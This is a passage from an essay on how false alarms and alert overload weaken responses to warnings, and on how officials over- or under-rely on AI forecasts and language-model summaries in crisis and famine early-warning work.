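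Bolton and Katok attribute the weakness of bare recommendations partly to a "cry wolf" effect. Each wrong forecast made students less likely to depart from their usual choice the next time, and the effect was more than 50% larger for students who saw only the advice. But the wrong forecasts include losses that occurred after the forecast had favoured taking the risk. With a cost of 75, these were probably most of the errors, so the result concerns wrong forecasts in general, not only false alarms. Students were also no less likely to heed an alarm near the end of the game than at the start, because practice made up for the loss of confidence.

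Stating a probability protects a forecaster only if the probability is roughly right. In *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023) asked members of the British public how much they would pay for protection against extreme weather over ten seasons. Every forecast gave a probability, and forecasts of 60% or more came with a warning. For one group, the researchers exaggerated half of the forecasts in the first nine seasons, showing risks of 60 to 85% when the true risk was 15 to 40%. On average, 57% of that group's warnings were false alarms, compared with 28% in a group with accurate forecasts.

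After those nine seasons, the group whose forecasts had exaggerated the risk paid less for protection when it received a warning. A third group, whose forecasts had understated the risk, paid more with or without a warning. Both effects were small compared with the effect of the stated probability, so people who had seen many false alarms still paid more at 80% than at 60%. It was reasonable of them to discount the warnings a little, since their forecaster had been exaggerating.

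People respond less sensibly to alarms when they can't tell true ones from false ones. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, describe earlier experiments in which most participants matched their response rate to the alarm's accuracy, answering about half of the alarms if half were right. This is a poor strategy, because an alarm that is worth answering at that accuracy is worth answering every time. In their own four experiments, with 256 participants, alarms were right between 10% and 90% of the time. When half or fewer were right, most participants ignored many of them.

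In the harvest example, 12 of the 25 warnings are right. An official who followed warnings only as often as they are right would follow 48% of them and pay about 116 million, far more than the 80 million she would pay if she followed them all. With the rarer alarm, six of the ten warnings are right, so she would follow 60% of them and pay 126 million. The lower threshold is still cheaper, even for an official who responds badly to false alarms.

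Participants ignored far fewer alarms when they could check each one against other data, even when checking took more effort, though adding another task to their workload changed the result. An official who receives a famine warning can often check it by asking the analyst what it is based on. People who hear a siren have less time. In Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, a resident of the American town of Carnation said that after repeated alarms she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, and the mayor described driving to the evacuation site and finding that nobody else came.

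### Tornado warnings and farmers' forecasts

About three-quarters of US tornado warnings in the early 2010s were false alarms, and researchers disagree about how much harm they did. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared US casualties from 1986 to 2004 and found that, other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12 to 29% and expected injuries by 14 to 32%.

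Deaths are only an indirect sign of how people respond to warnings. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed households within a month of severe weather and asked what they had done. People in counties with a higher false alarm ratio were less likely to have protected themselves. The researchers estimated that the odds of taking protective action were about 18% lower where the ratio was ten percentage points higher.

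But those people didn't seem to know how often their warnings were wrong. 65% rated the frequency of false alarms as 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, although most of the counties had false alarm ratios above 50%. The actual ratio didn't predict their answers after controlling for other factors. It is odd that people don't remember false alarms if past ones lead them to ignore warnings. They may learn from experience without being able to say what they have learned, or the counties may differ in other ways that affect both warnings and behaviour. Trainor and colleagues advise caution about the result, and cite earlier studies of hurricanes, tornadoes and floods that found no such effect.

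*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a survey in the southeastern United States, found that neither a county's false alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people took shelter. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter. One possible explanation is that cautious people notice every warning and so remember more of the false ones.

Farmers resemble the officials who use crisis forecasts, because both repeatedly decide whether to spend money based on a probability. In *Weathering Climate Change*, Surendra, Cole and Harigaya (2025) had farmers play games for money with probabilistic weather forecasts. Farmers who experienced false alarms did worse in later rounds. They were also willing to pay less for a real forecast service, in a procedure designed to reveal what it was worth to them. So stating probabilities doesn't always prevent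 false alarms from doing harm. Brief training in probability helped only a little, and false alarms reduced the gains from it.

### When there are too many alerts

*Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, 2023) used location data from 17 million mobile devices to study how people in Ukraine moved after more than 3,000 air raid alerts. People moved quickly to shelter at first, but the response weakened over time. A University of Chicago version of the study, *Civil response to government alerts declines during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, estimates that the response to alerts prevented 35 to 45% of the casualties that would otherwise have occurred.

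People responded less to the alerts over time, and neither learning how accurate the alerts were nor finding better ways to shelter could explain the decline. The response was weakest when people had lived under a long state of emergency, which suggests that they had grown used to the alerts. If people had kept responding as they did at first, 8 to 15% of the casualties in later periods could have been avoided. In June 2026, Reuters' *After narrow escape, air raid sirens spark panic for a Kyiv child* reported that some people still rushed to shelter while others ignored the sirens.

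Hospitals have studied the volume of alerts for longer. Their software warns doctors about allergies, doses and dangerous drug combinations, and records each time a doctor overrides a warning. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites a study in which doctors overrode 49 to 96% of drug interaction alerts, depending on the health system, with a median of 87%.

A high override rate doesn't prove that doctors have stopped paying attention. The same review describes a hospital where doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of which were clinically insignificant. A doctor who overrode 92% of the alerts might have been right every time. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a study of alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts. For 650 of those, they gave a sensible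 response, saying they would measure the blood pressure again, review the patient's records or discuss the matter with the patient.

Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia about what happens before they dismiss an alert. Some failed to notice alerts at all, and one called them "part of the furniture". Others recognised an alert by its title or layout and dismissed it without reading the rest, often without feeling tired. Others were worn down by having to interpret each alert. A doctor who had made a mistake might start reading alerts carefully again, but the habit of dismissing them usually returned. These cases all look the same in override counts, as does a quick and correct decision.

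Nurses in British hospitals who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than ten, according to the review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*. The review notes that the study behind this finding relied partly on nurses' own reports and observed them only once. Nurses with more alerts may also have had sicker patients and less time. Better evidence would show whether doctors miss more of the important alerts as the total rises.

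Hiding repeated alerts to reduce their number can go badly wrong. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested a widely used model that estimates every 15 minutes a hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The test covered 31,951 hospital stays, and the model ran silently, so its alerts could not tire anyone.

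The model raised six false alerts for every true one when each patient counted once, and 24 when each hourly prediction counted separately. Its ability to rank patients by risk also looked much worse on the second count. The chance that it scored a case of sepsis higher than a case without it fell from 86% to 62%, where 50% is no better than guessing.

When the researchers simulated muting the model for eight hours after each alert, the figure fell to 53%. This is probably because patients who go on to develop sepsis often set off alerts too early. Those alerts count as false alarms, and muting the model after them hides later alerts that would have been correct. An early-warning system that dropped a district from its list for six months after a false alarm could have the same problem. A slow drought often produces several early warnings before the crisis, so the system would be most likely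 to drop districts where the danger was growing.

The choice between counting countries and counting warnings also matters for crisis forecasts. If a country is on a monthly warning list for ten months and war begins the month after the last warning, a forecaster could report either one country correctly identified or nine false alarms and one correct warning. Officials receive all ten warnings, so a published record should include the second count.

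### When acting brings blame

PrepareCenter's *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note for people who issue warnings, says that people who act on a false alarm can feel foolish for having believed it. Officials face that embarrassment in public. In June 2026 Wellington declared a state of emergency because of forecast ocean swells, and hundreds of people left their homes. When the damage turned out to be limited, critics asked whether the authorities had overreacted, according to Eaves, Dyer and Renwick in *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems*. Two months earlier, as a cyclone approached, a mayor in Hawke's Bay had refused to join other councils in declaring an emergency and suggested the country was becoming "woke" about such declarations.

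Fear of blame can make an official less willing to act even if she trusts the forecaster completely. In the earlier example, it keeps her from acting on forecasts below 80%. If a much-publicised false alarm doubles the blame she expects for another, her threshold rises to 89%.

Researchers can separate the three causes by changing one thing at a time. If people are learning that a source is unreliable, their response should depend on the share of warnings that are wrong. If they are getting used to warnings, their response should weaken as the number of warnings rises, even when every warning is right. If they fear blame, their response should weaken most after a false alarm that led to visible action and public criticism, and less after one they privately ignored.

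### The official with a monthly list

A foreign ministry official who covers one country and receives a monthly list of conflict risks cannot easily tell from her own experience whether the forecaster is reliable. If her country has a steady 5% chance of an outbreak each month, just above the cut-off that Mueller and Rauh found had the lowest total cost, the chance of a full year without an outbreak is 54%. More than half of officials in her position would therefore see twelve false alarms in a row from a perfectly calibrated forecaster, and could easily conclude that the list was useless.

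The decision maker receives too few warnings to be exhausted by their number alone, as a nurse with 20 alerts a shift might be. Repetition is a bigger problem. If the same countries appear on the list every month in the same colour, she may stop reading before she reaches the one whose colour has changed. She also has to find time for the list among all her other reports.

Blame is probably the strongest influence on a donor official, because she spends public money and answers to superiors. Bailey's interviews with donors support this, but interviews can't show how much a particular false alarm changes the next decision. The experiments tested students, farmers and members of the public, and the field studies followed residents, patients and hospital staff. None of them was deciding whether to send government money abroad.

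A ministry could fairly easily measure how the number of warnings affects its staff. For a year, it could send half its country desks the full list of countries each month and the other half only the countries whose risk had changed noticeably. It could then compare how often staff asked for a briefing, proposed a response or missed a rise in risk. How officials learn from false alarms would be harder to test because crises are rare, but an exercise could give them several simulated years of warnings in an afternoon. Some would get accurate probabilities with many false alarms, and others would get exaggerated probabilities.

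### What might keep officials responding

Stating the probability has the best experimental support. Seeing it helped LeClerc and Joslyn's students more than a modest cut in false alarms did, and it made Bolton and Katok's students much more willing to depart from their usual choice. The forecaster should also state the probability over a period that matches the ministry official's decision. A 5% risk each month is a 46% risk over the year if the risk stays steady, and the official would be much better prepared by the annual figure than by a monthly warning, whether or not a crisis comes.

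Probabilities can also discourage people from acting when the threshold for action is low. In one of LeClerc's earlier experiments, when the chance of frost was about 17 to 23% and salting was still the better choice, students who saw the probability salted less than those who saw only a temperature. Thresholds for acting to prevent famine or war are often in that range or below it. A forecaster can reduce the problem by putting the official's own threshold beside the probability, as in "a 20% risk, which is above the 13% at which early action pays for itself". Bolton and Katok's results for students who saw both a probability and advice suggest that this would do little harm.

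Explaining in advance how the advice works seems to help less than giving the number. In a second experiment with 118 students, Bolton and Katok told some of them that the recommendation came from comparing the cost with the expected loss. The explanation slightly reduced the effect of wrong forecasts but did not clearly make students more likely to follow the advice.

Forecasters can also issue fewer warnings by raising the threshold, as US tornado forecasters have done. They now raise fewer false alarms, but miss more tornadoes and give people less warning time, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms has merit. But his study with Sutter found that false alarms and warning time affected casualties about equally, so giving up warning time for fewer false alarms would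 probably not save lives.

Better targeting can reduce false alarms without missing more crises. When US tornado warnings covered whole counties, people spent an average of 234 million hours a year under them between 1996 and 2004, at an estimated cost of $2.7 billion, according to *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings*. Drawing the warning around the storm spares people in the rest of the county. Crisis forecasters could likewise name the three districts at risk instead of the whole country, and warn only the officials who can act. This helps only if the forecast is accurate enough to distinguish the risk in one district from another. Otherwise, narrower warnings will miss more crises.

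Grading warnings is another way to keep officials from judging them all by the least reliable ones. In the harvest example, a forecaster could call the ten districts at 60% "high risk" and the 15 at 40% "raised risk". Four of the first group and nine of the second would be false alarms, and an official could judge each grade on its own record. Hospitals have tried tiered alerts, but so far the evidence comes from single sites. Grades are also of little use if almost every warning gets the top grade or if places never change grade.

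Forecasters can explain a false alarm afterwards, and according to PrepareCenter's guidance, people who understand why a warning was wrong usually respond as well to the next one. Eaves and colleagues want public reviews after emergencies, which California already requires. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what "false alarm" meant, 41% described a reasonable warning about something that didn't happen, and 35% described a warning that nobody should have given. These studies didn't test whether an explanation can move someone from the second view to the first, or whether that would change what they do next time.

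If an official is worried about blame, the explanation has to reach the people who might blame her. A forecaster could write to her and her minister at the end of the season: "In March we gave 15 districts a 40% chance of harvest failure. Six harvests failed. Yours did not, but protecting it was a sound decision on the evidence available then." The forecaster would have to be equally frank when the forecasts did badly. Suppose only one of the 15 harvests had failed. If the 40% forecasts were right and the districts' weather was independent, so few failures would occur in only about one season in 200, so the letter should say that the forecasts were probably too high.

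## What makes people follow AI advice too much or too little

An official who stops acting on a well-calibrated forecast after a run of false alarms is under-relying on it. AI makes over-reliance easier, because a system can produce a precise figure and fluent reasons for any district, even one for which it has almost no data. Forecasters have to guard against both mistakes, and a change that reduces one often increases the other.

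### Counting both mistakes

Researchers usually measure reliance by asking a person for an answer, showing her the AI's advice and then asking her again. Raees and Papangelis (2026) found this order in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Researchers can then compare how often the person is right before and after seeing the advice, and how often the AI is right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) also counts how often people follow right advice, follow wrong advice (over-reliance), reject right advice (under-reliance) and reject wrong advice.

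The share of advice that people accept means little without these counts. Suppose an official and an AI system disagree about whether each of 100 districts will reach Phase 4. She adopts the AI's answer for 70 of them, but she can't tell when it is right, so she accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate. The table shows the result for a good system and a poor one.

| | AI right in 90 of the 100 | AI right in 40 of the 100 |
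|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 63 | 28 |
| Wrong advice followed | 7 | 42 |
| Right advice rejected | 27 | 12 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 3 | 18 |
| Her correct final answers | 66 | 46 |
| Correct if she always followed the AI | 90 | 40 |
| Correct if she never did | 10 | 60 |

Accepting 70% of the advice is far too little with the good system and far too much with the poor one. But even with the poor system, 70% could be a good rate if she chose well which advice to follow. If she followed all 40 pieces of right advice and only 30 of the 60 wrong ones, she would be right 70 times, more often than she or the AI would be alone. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formally distinguishes between the loss from following advice too often or too rarely and the loss from failing to tell good advice from bad.

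The counts also give every mistake equal weight, but in crisis work some mistakes do more harm than others. In the earlier harvest example, an official who believes a wrong warning wastes 2 million on protection, while one who believes a wrong all-clear loses 10 million. An agency that tests its staff should therefore count over-reliance on reassuring forecasts separately.

When the advice is a probability, researchers can measure the weight of advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how far people shift their answer towards the AI's. If an official thinks the risk of famine is 20%, sees an AI forecast of 50% and settles on 30%, she has moved a third of the way. If she and the model have been equally accurate in the past and their errors are unrelated, she should move halfway, or further if the model has been more accurate.

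### How people respond to an AI adviser

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports on teams of people who answered questions with help from AI systems. The teams did not follow correct advice in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped them, and they switched to a wrong answer in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with a correct one. Strong teams tended to rely too little on the AI, and weak teams too much.

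How often teams misjudged AI advice depended heavily on agreement. Teams missed the right advice 64.5% of the time when one AI system backed their wrong answer, and they abandoned a right answer more than 10% of the time when the AI systems agreed on a wrong one. An official who gets the same answer about a district from two chatbots will probably feel much surer of it.

Agreement among several AI models gives an official less reason to trust a forecast than she may think. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 questions from Metaculus to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which come from three different companies. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they move together exactly. Part of that is unavoidable, since two forecasters who both say 50% make the same error whatever happens, but Spiro cites a usual range of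 0.1 to 0.3 for people. All three models also overestimated the chance that the events would happen. Today's models forecast much better than these older ones, but models that learn from the same text could still make the same mistakes. An official who wants a second opinion should get one from a source that uses different data, such as an analyst who has talked to traders.

People forecast better with AI help. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) had 991 online participants answer six forecasting questions. Some could consult an assistant instructed to follow the habits of the best human forecasters. Others had an assistant instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates, and a control group had a weaker model that gave no numerical predictions. Both assistants improved accuracy by 24% to 28% over the control group. After the researchers removed one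 question with extreme results, the improvement was 41% with the first assistant and 29% with the overconfident one.

An assistant built to give poor advice still helped, which is encouraging. But the study compared groups of people, so it doesn't show whether people using the assistant did better than the assistant would have done alone. If they did worse, an agency would get more accurate forecasts by using the assistant's figures directly. An average over six questions can also hide cases in which the overconfident assistant led people to badly wrong forecasts, which would worry an official facing a rare disaster.

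An official may also ask a chatbot about a forecast that an agency has sent her. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 online participants played a city manager who made a forecast, saw advice and then revised the forecast. When they had advice from both an organisation's AI and a personal AI, they gave their own first estimate about a third of the weight and divided the rest between the two AIs.

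A chatbot's answer can change a decision. Suppose an official will act if she thinks the risk of a crisis is above 25%. She thinks it is 20%, the agency says 40%, and she weighs the two equally, so she settles on 30% and acts. If a chatbot then tells her 10% and she gives all three equal weight, she settles on 23% and waits. Liu and Sinchaisri work out how an adviser who expects the chatbot to be consulted could exaggerate to cancel its influence. Here the agency would have to say 60%, although it believes 40%. If the official didn't consult the chatbot after all, she would end up at 40% instead of 30%. In the experiment, a simple version of this correction reduced the average error but didn't remove it. The agency would also be publishing a probability it doesn't believe, which would damage its forecasting record. It would do better to find out what the popular chatbots are likely to answer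 and explain in the warning why its figure differs.

### Showing how sure the AI is

Stating an AI system's confidence has so far had only modest success in helping people trust it when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which about 200 people saw an explanation of the AI's verdict, an explanation of its uncertainty, or neither. The explanations made no difference to how confident people were in their decisions or how much they said they relied on the AI. People were only slightly more confident when the AI was sure, averaging about 5.9 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 5.5 to 5.7 when it wasn't. They were also almost as confident after wrong advice as after right advice.

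Some ways of showing uncertainty can backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compares marking uncertainty on single words of a language model's answer, marking it on the relations the answer describes, and giving one statement about the whole answer. Marking single words made people agree with the AI more often without helping them find its errors. Marking relations led people to click fewer links and search the web less, apparently because they treated the marks as a substitute for checking. A statement about the whole answer made people less sure of their own final answers, which may be appropriate if the answers are often wrong. Decision makers might therefore check a famine report less if it shaded each sentence by confidence, because it could look more careful than a plain one.

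Cautious wording tends to lower people's trust in all of an AI system's answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites an earlier study in which people accepted fewer answers when the AI hedged, but their overall accuracy did not improve because they rejected right answers along with wrong ones. Hedging had replaced over-reliance with under-reliance.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people can judge from a language model's prose whether its answer is right. They showed 301 people in the United States, recruited online, answers from three models that are now old, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models' internal confidence, which users don't normally see, was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 75 to 78% of the time. The participants'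 estimates were higher for the right answer only 59 to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Participants generally overestimated the accuracy of the multiple-choice answers. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at spotting errors.

In one study, participants were better at judging a model's answers when its wording matched its internal confidence, so that it wrote "I am not sure" when its confidence was low. But their own answers didn't improve. They agreed with the model 82% of the time, and when they disagreed they were right 33% of the time, against 39% for the model on the same questions. They knew when to doubt the model but had no better answer of their own. An official without local knowledge would be in the same position if a system reported low confidence in its forecast for a district, unless she could ask an analyst or order a survey.

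### When a language model passes the forecast on

Many officials will read forecasts in summaries written by language models, and those summaries may leave out the uncertainty. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, checked 4,900 summaries by ten models for conclusions broader than those in the scientific texts they summarised. In an invented example from crisis work, a model might shorten "households that received early cash in Bangladesh in 2020 ate better" to "early cash improves diets", or turn it into advice, such as "agencies should pay cash early".

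When summarising texts, ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 broadened the conclusions in 26 to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries of medical articles as in experts' summaries of the same articles. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, while setting their randomness to zero cut the odds by 76%. Claude models broadened conclusions least. The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones tended to do worse, so an agency shouldn't assume that an upgrade has solved the problem.

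A test on medical notes is closer to the task of writing a crisis summary. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, collected 1,200 documents with 9,184 findings, each with a phrase such as "likely", "cannot exclude" or "no evidence of". They had three models summarise the notes for other doctors or rewrite them in plain language for patients, then checked the findings that remained. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The other two models did about as well or worse.

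| Task | Original degree of certainty kept | Qualifying phrase dropped, finding stated as definite |
|---|---|---|
| Summary for doctors | 46% | 38% |
| Same, with an instruction to keep uncertain statements | 63% | 24% |
| Plain-language version for patients | 39% | 43% |
| Same, with that instruction | 46% | 37% |

When the models distorted the certainty of a finding, they nearly always overstated it, and the distortion was worst in the version for readers least able to notice it. The software that labelled the findings was right only about 82% of the time, so the percentages are rough. Still, if an aide's chatbot summarises a report and a minister's chatbot then summarises the summary, only about 40% of the findings would keep their original certainty, even at the best rate in the table and assuming the second model does no better than the first.

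The strongest models are better at putting an event's likelihood into words, but not a forecast's uncertainty. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) gave nine models lists of 100 simulated probabilities, for example of a catastrophic flood in a region next year. The models chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and another for how uncertain the forecast was. GPT-5.4, the strongest model, chose likelihood phrases that were on average 8 percentage points from the values experts attach to them. Most of the others were off by 24 to 41 points, and all nine tended to overstate the likelihood.

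All nine models described the uncertainty badly, mostly choosing middling phrases such as "somewhat certain" whatever was in the list. Giving them the summary statistics in advance didn't help. The test was hard partly because all the simulated forecasts were fairly certain. Even in the least certain ones, the probabilities were typically within about seven percentage points of the average. A model might do better with two forecasts of 10% and 50% for the same district, where the disagreement is obvious.

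An agency can avoid much of this by having software, rather than the language model, insert the forecast. The software can copy a sentence such as "There is a 30% chance that the district will reach Phase 4 or worse by 31 March" into the summary, and reject any version in which the number, place or date has changed. The text the model writes around that sentence can still mislead by describing the crisis as if it were certain, so someone should read it without the number and say what probability it suggests. If they say 80% when the forecast is 30%, the text needs rewriting. A language model could do some of this checking. When Du and colleagues asked Gemini directly how certain a phrase was, it chose the right one of five levels 78% of the time, although it often lost the same distinctions when summarising.

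*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes training that makes a model's hedges match its confidence. This would help with the model's own answers, but a summary of someone else's forecast also has to keep that forecaster's uncertainty, which may differ from the model's.

When a language model also makes the forecast, officials can check its probabilities for contradictions before the outcome is known. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models for the probabilities of related events in stock returns and calculated how much money a gambler could be sure of winning by betting against the answers. For example, a model might give a 30% chance that a famine will begin by March and a 20% chance that it will begin by June. Both can't be right, since a famine that has begun by March has also begun by June. A gambler could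 sell a bet on March for 30 dollars and buy one on June for 20, each paying 100, and keep at least 10 dollars whatever happened. Andrews and Sarkar found substantial inconsistencies of this kind, and irrelevant details in the question could make them ten times larger. An agency could ask a model for several related probabilities in every district and send contradictory answers to an analyst, though consistent answers could still be wrong.

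### Officials and emergency managers

The forecasting experiments and the study of language models' prose used online participants, and the summary test involved no readers. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 studies tested novices. SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a rapid review by European science academies for the European Commission, calls the evidence on use by analysts, incident managers and field teams "relatively sparse".

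Some of the review's best evidence on experience comes from research on recognising cancer, where people with less relevant experience accepted an AI's suggestions faster and more often than experienced practitioners did. Uncertainty strengthened the tendency to believe the AI. An official who has just moved to a country desk is probably more like the inexperienced group. Foreign ministries and aid agencies move staff often, so forecasts may go to the officials least able to judge them.

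SAPEA also describes how the relief organisation Rescue Global used a system to sort reports from the ground and draft plans after the 2015 earthquake in Nepal. Responders short of time started from the system's drafts. They then used it to monitor whether the assumptions behind a plan still held, which left them free to compare alternatives. Monitoring seems a safer use than drafting, because an alert about a blocked road prompts people to reconsider a plan, whereas they may be tempted to approve a finished draft as it is. Judging whether the responders relied too much on the drafts would have required a record of which drafts they changed and how the plans turned out.

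According to SAPEA, people become overconfident in AI when they don't understand whether the model suits the crisis they face, how uncertain its output is, and whether they can change or reverse what it suggests. SAPEA doesn't attribute this overconfidence to a lack of explanations. For example, a model that assesses building damage from satellite pictures performs worse in a region with different buildings, and a user wouldn't learn that from an explanation of how it reached a result.

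### What the proposed remedies do

Raees and Papangelis found that attempts to improve how people rely on AI helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. An agency should therefore test a remedy on its own staff before adopting it, and count both how often they follow wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice.

Some evidence supports showing decision makers a system's track record. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites research by Rechkemmer and Yin, who found that a model's stated confidence affects whether people think it is right, but the accuracy they observe has more effect on whether they follow it. A track record can lower trust in a poor system and raise it in a good one, but a record that is too general can lead people to follow advice too much or too little. For example, FEWS NET's overall accuracy of 78% overstates its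 accuracy in South Sudan (60%) and understates it in Uganda (92%).

A track record also has to be accurate. Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026), in *Programming Prescience*, interviewed 15 people who had built prizewinning forecasting bots. Many had tested their bots piecemeal, and some worried that the bots could find information published after the events they were supposed to predict. SAPEA cites research showing that people may avoid an algorithm after they see it make a mistake, so one conspicuous error can undermine even an accurate record of forecasts made in advance. A forecaster who expects to miss some crises should say so when she presents the record, since officials will be harder to persuade after a miss.

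SAPEA recommends telling users when not to use a model, which includes flagging cases unlike its training data. A flag reduces over-reliance on the model in the cases it marks, but whether decisions improve depends on what the official does instead. If a model is right about only ten of 20 flagged districts, overriding it helps only if the official, or the analyst she calls, would get more than ten right. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes a study in which showing the AI's confidence didn't improve decisions because people also struggled with the cases where the AI was unsure. Flags can also do harm in unflagged cases if officials take the absence of a flag as a guarantee and stop checking. Flags work best when they automatically send the district to someone with other information, such as a field office that can visit a market.

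Asking officials for their own judgement before showing them the forecast should reduce over-reliance, because they can compare the two instead of simply approving the forecast. SAPEA reports that prompts like this, which make people think before they accept advice, can lower inappropriate reliance. But officials who are confident in their own judgement may then rely on the forecast too little. In an exploratory analysis of 27 people solving visual puzzles, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that participants who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 82% of the time when they were least confident in their own, but only 36% of the time when they were most confident.

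Sticking with a confident first answer is sensible if confident people are usually right. When the security officials Friedman tested gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, they were right only about 60% of the time, so they would often cling to a wrong first answer. An office could ask officials for their first estimates privately and as probabilities, which would make later changes less embarrassing and give the office the record it needs to work out how much weight each person should give the model. Most experiments ask for the person's answer first, whereas an official normally sees the forecast before she has formed a view. The experiments may therefore understate how much officials over-rely on AI forecasts in practice.

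Forecasters can also give a range or a set of answers, so that officials have no single answer to follow blindly. In Somalia, FEWS NET named the right phase 62% of the time and a phase that was too severe 27% of the time. If it had published each projected phase together with the one below, the pair would have included the right phase up to 88% of the time. An official who would respond the same way to Phases 3 and 4 can use a forecast of "Phase 3 or 4" just as well as a single phase, and is less likely to act on a wrong answer. But an official who ships emergency food only for Phase 4 has to choose between the two herself, and may ignore the forecast and rely on her own impression. Forecasters can avoid this by giving a probability for each phase.

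Giving officials reasons the forecast could be wrong prompts them to question it, as good analysts do anyway. SAPEA reports that structured prompts to reconsider an AI's output can reduce misplaced reliance, especially if they are designed around the mistakes people are likely to make. But officials who would rather wait can quote an argument against a sound warning to justify the delay. If hedges lower trust in right and wrong answers alike, a list of objections may do the same. The forecaster can limit this by arguing in both directions and saying how much each argument would change the figure: "We put the risk of famine by July at 40%. If traders bring in as much grain as last year, it would be about 25%. If the port closes, it would be about 60%." Officials who know something about the port or the traders can then adjust the forecast by a sensible amount, while others have no reason to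 move from 40%.
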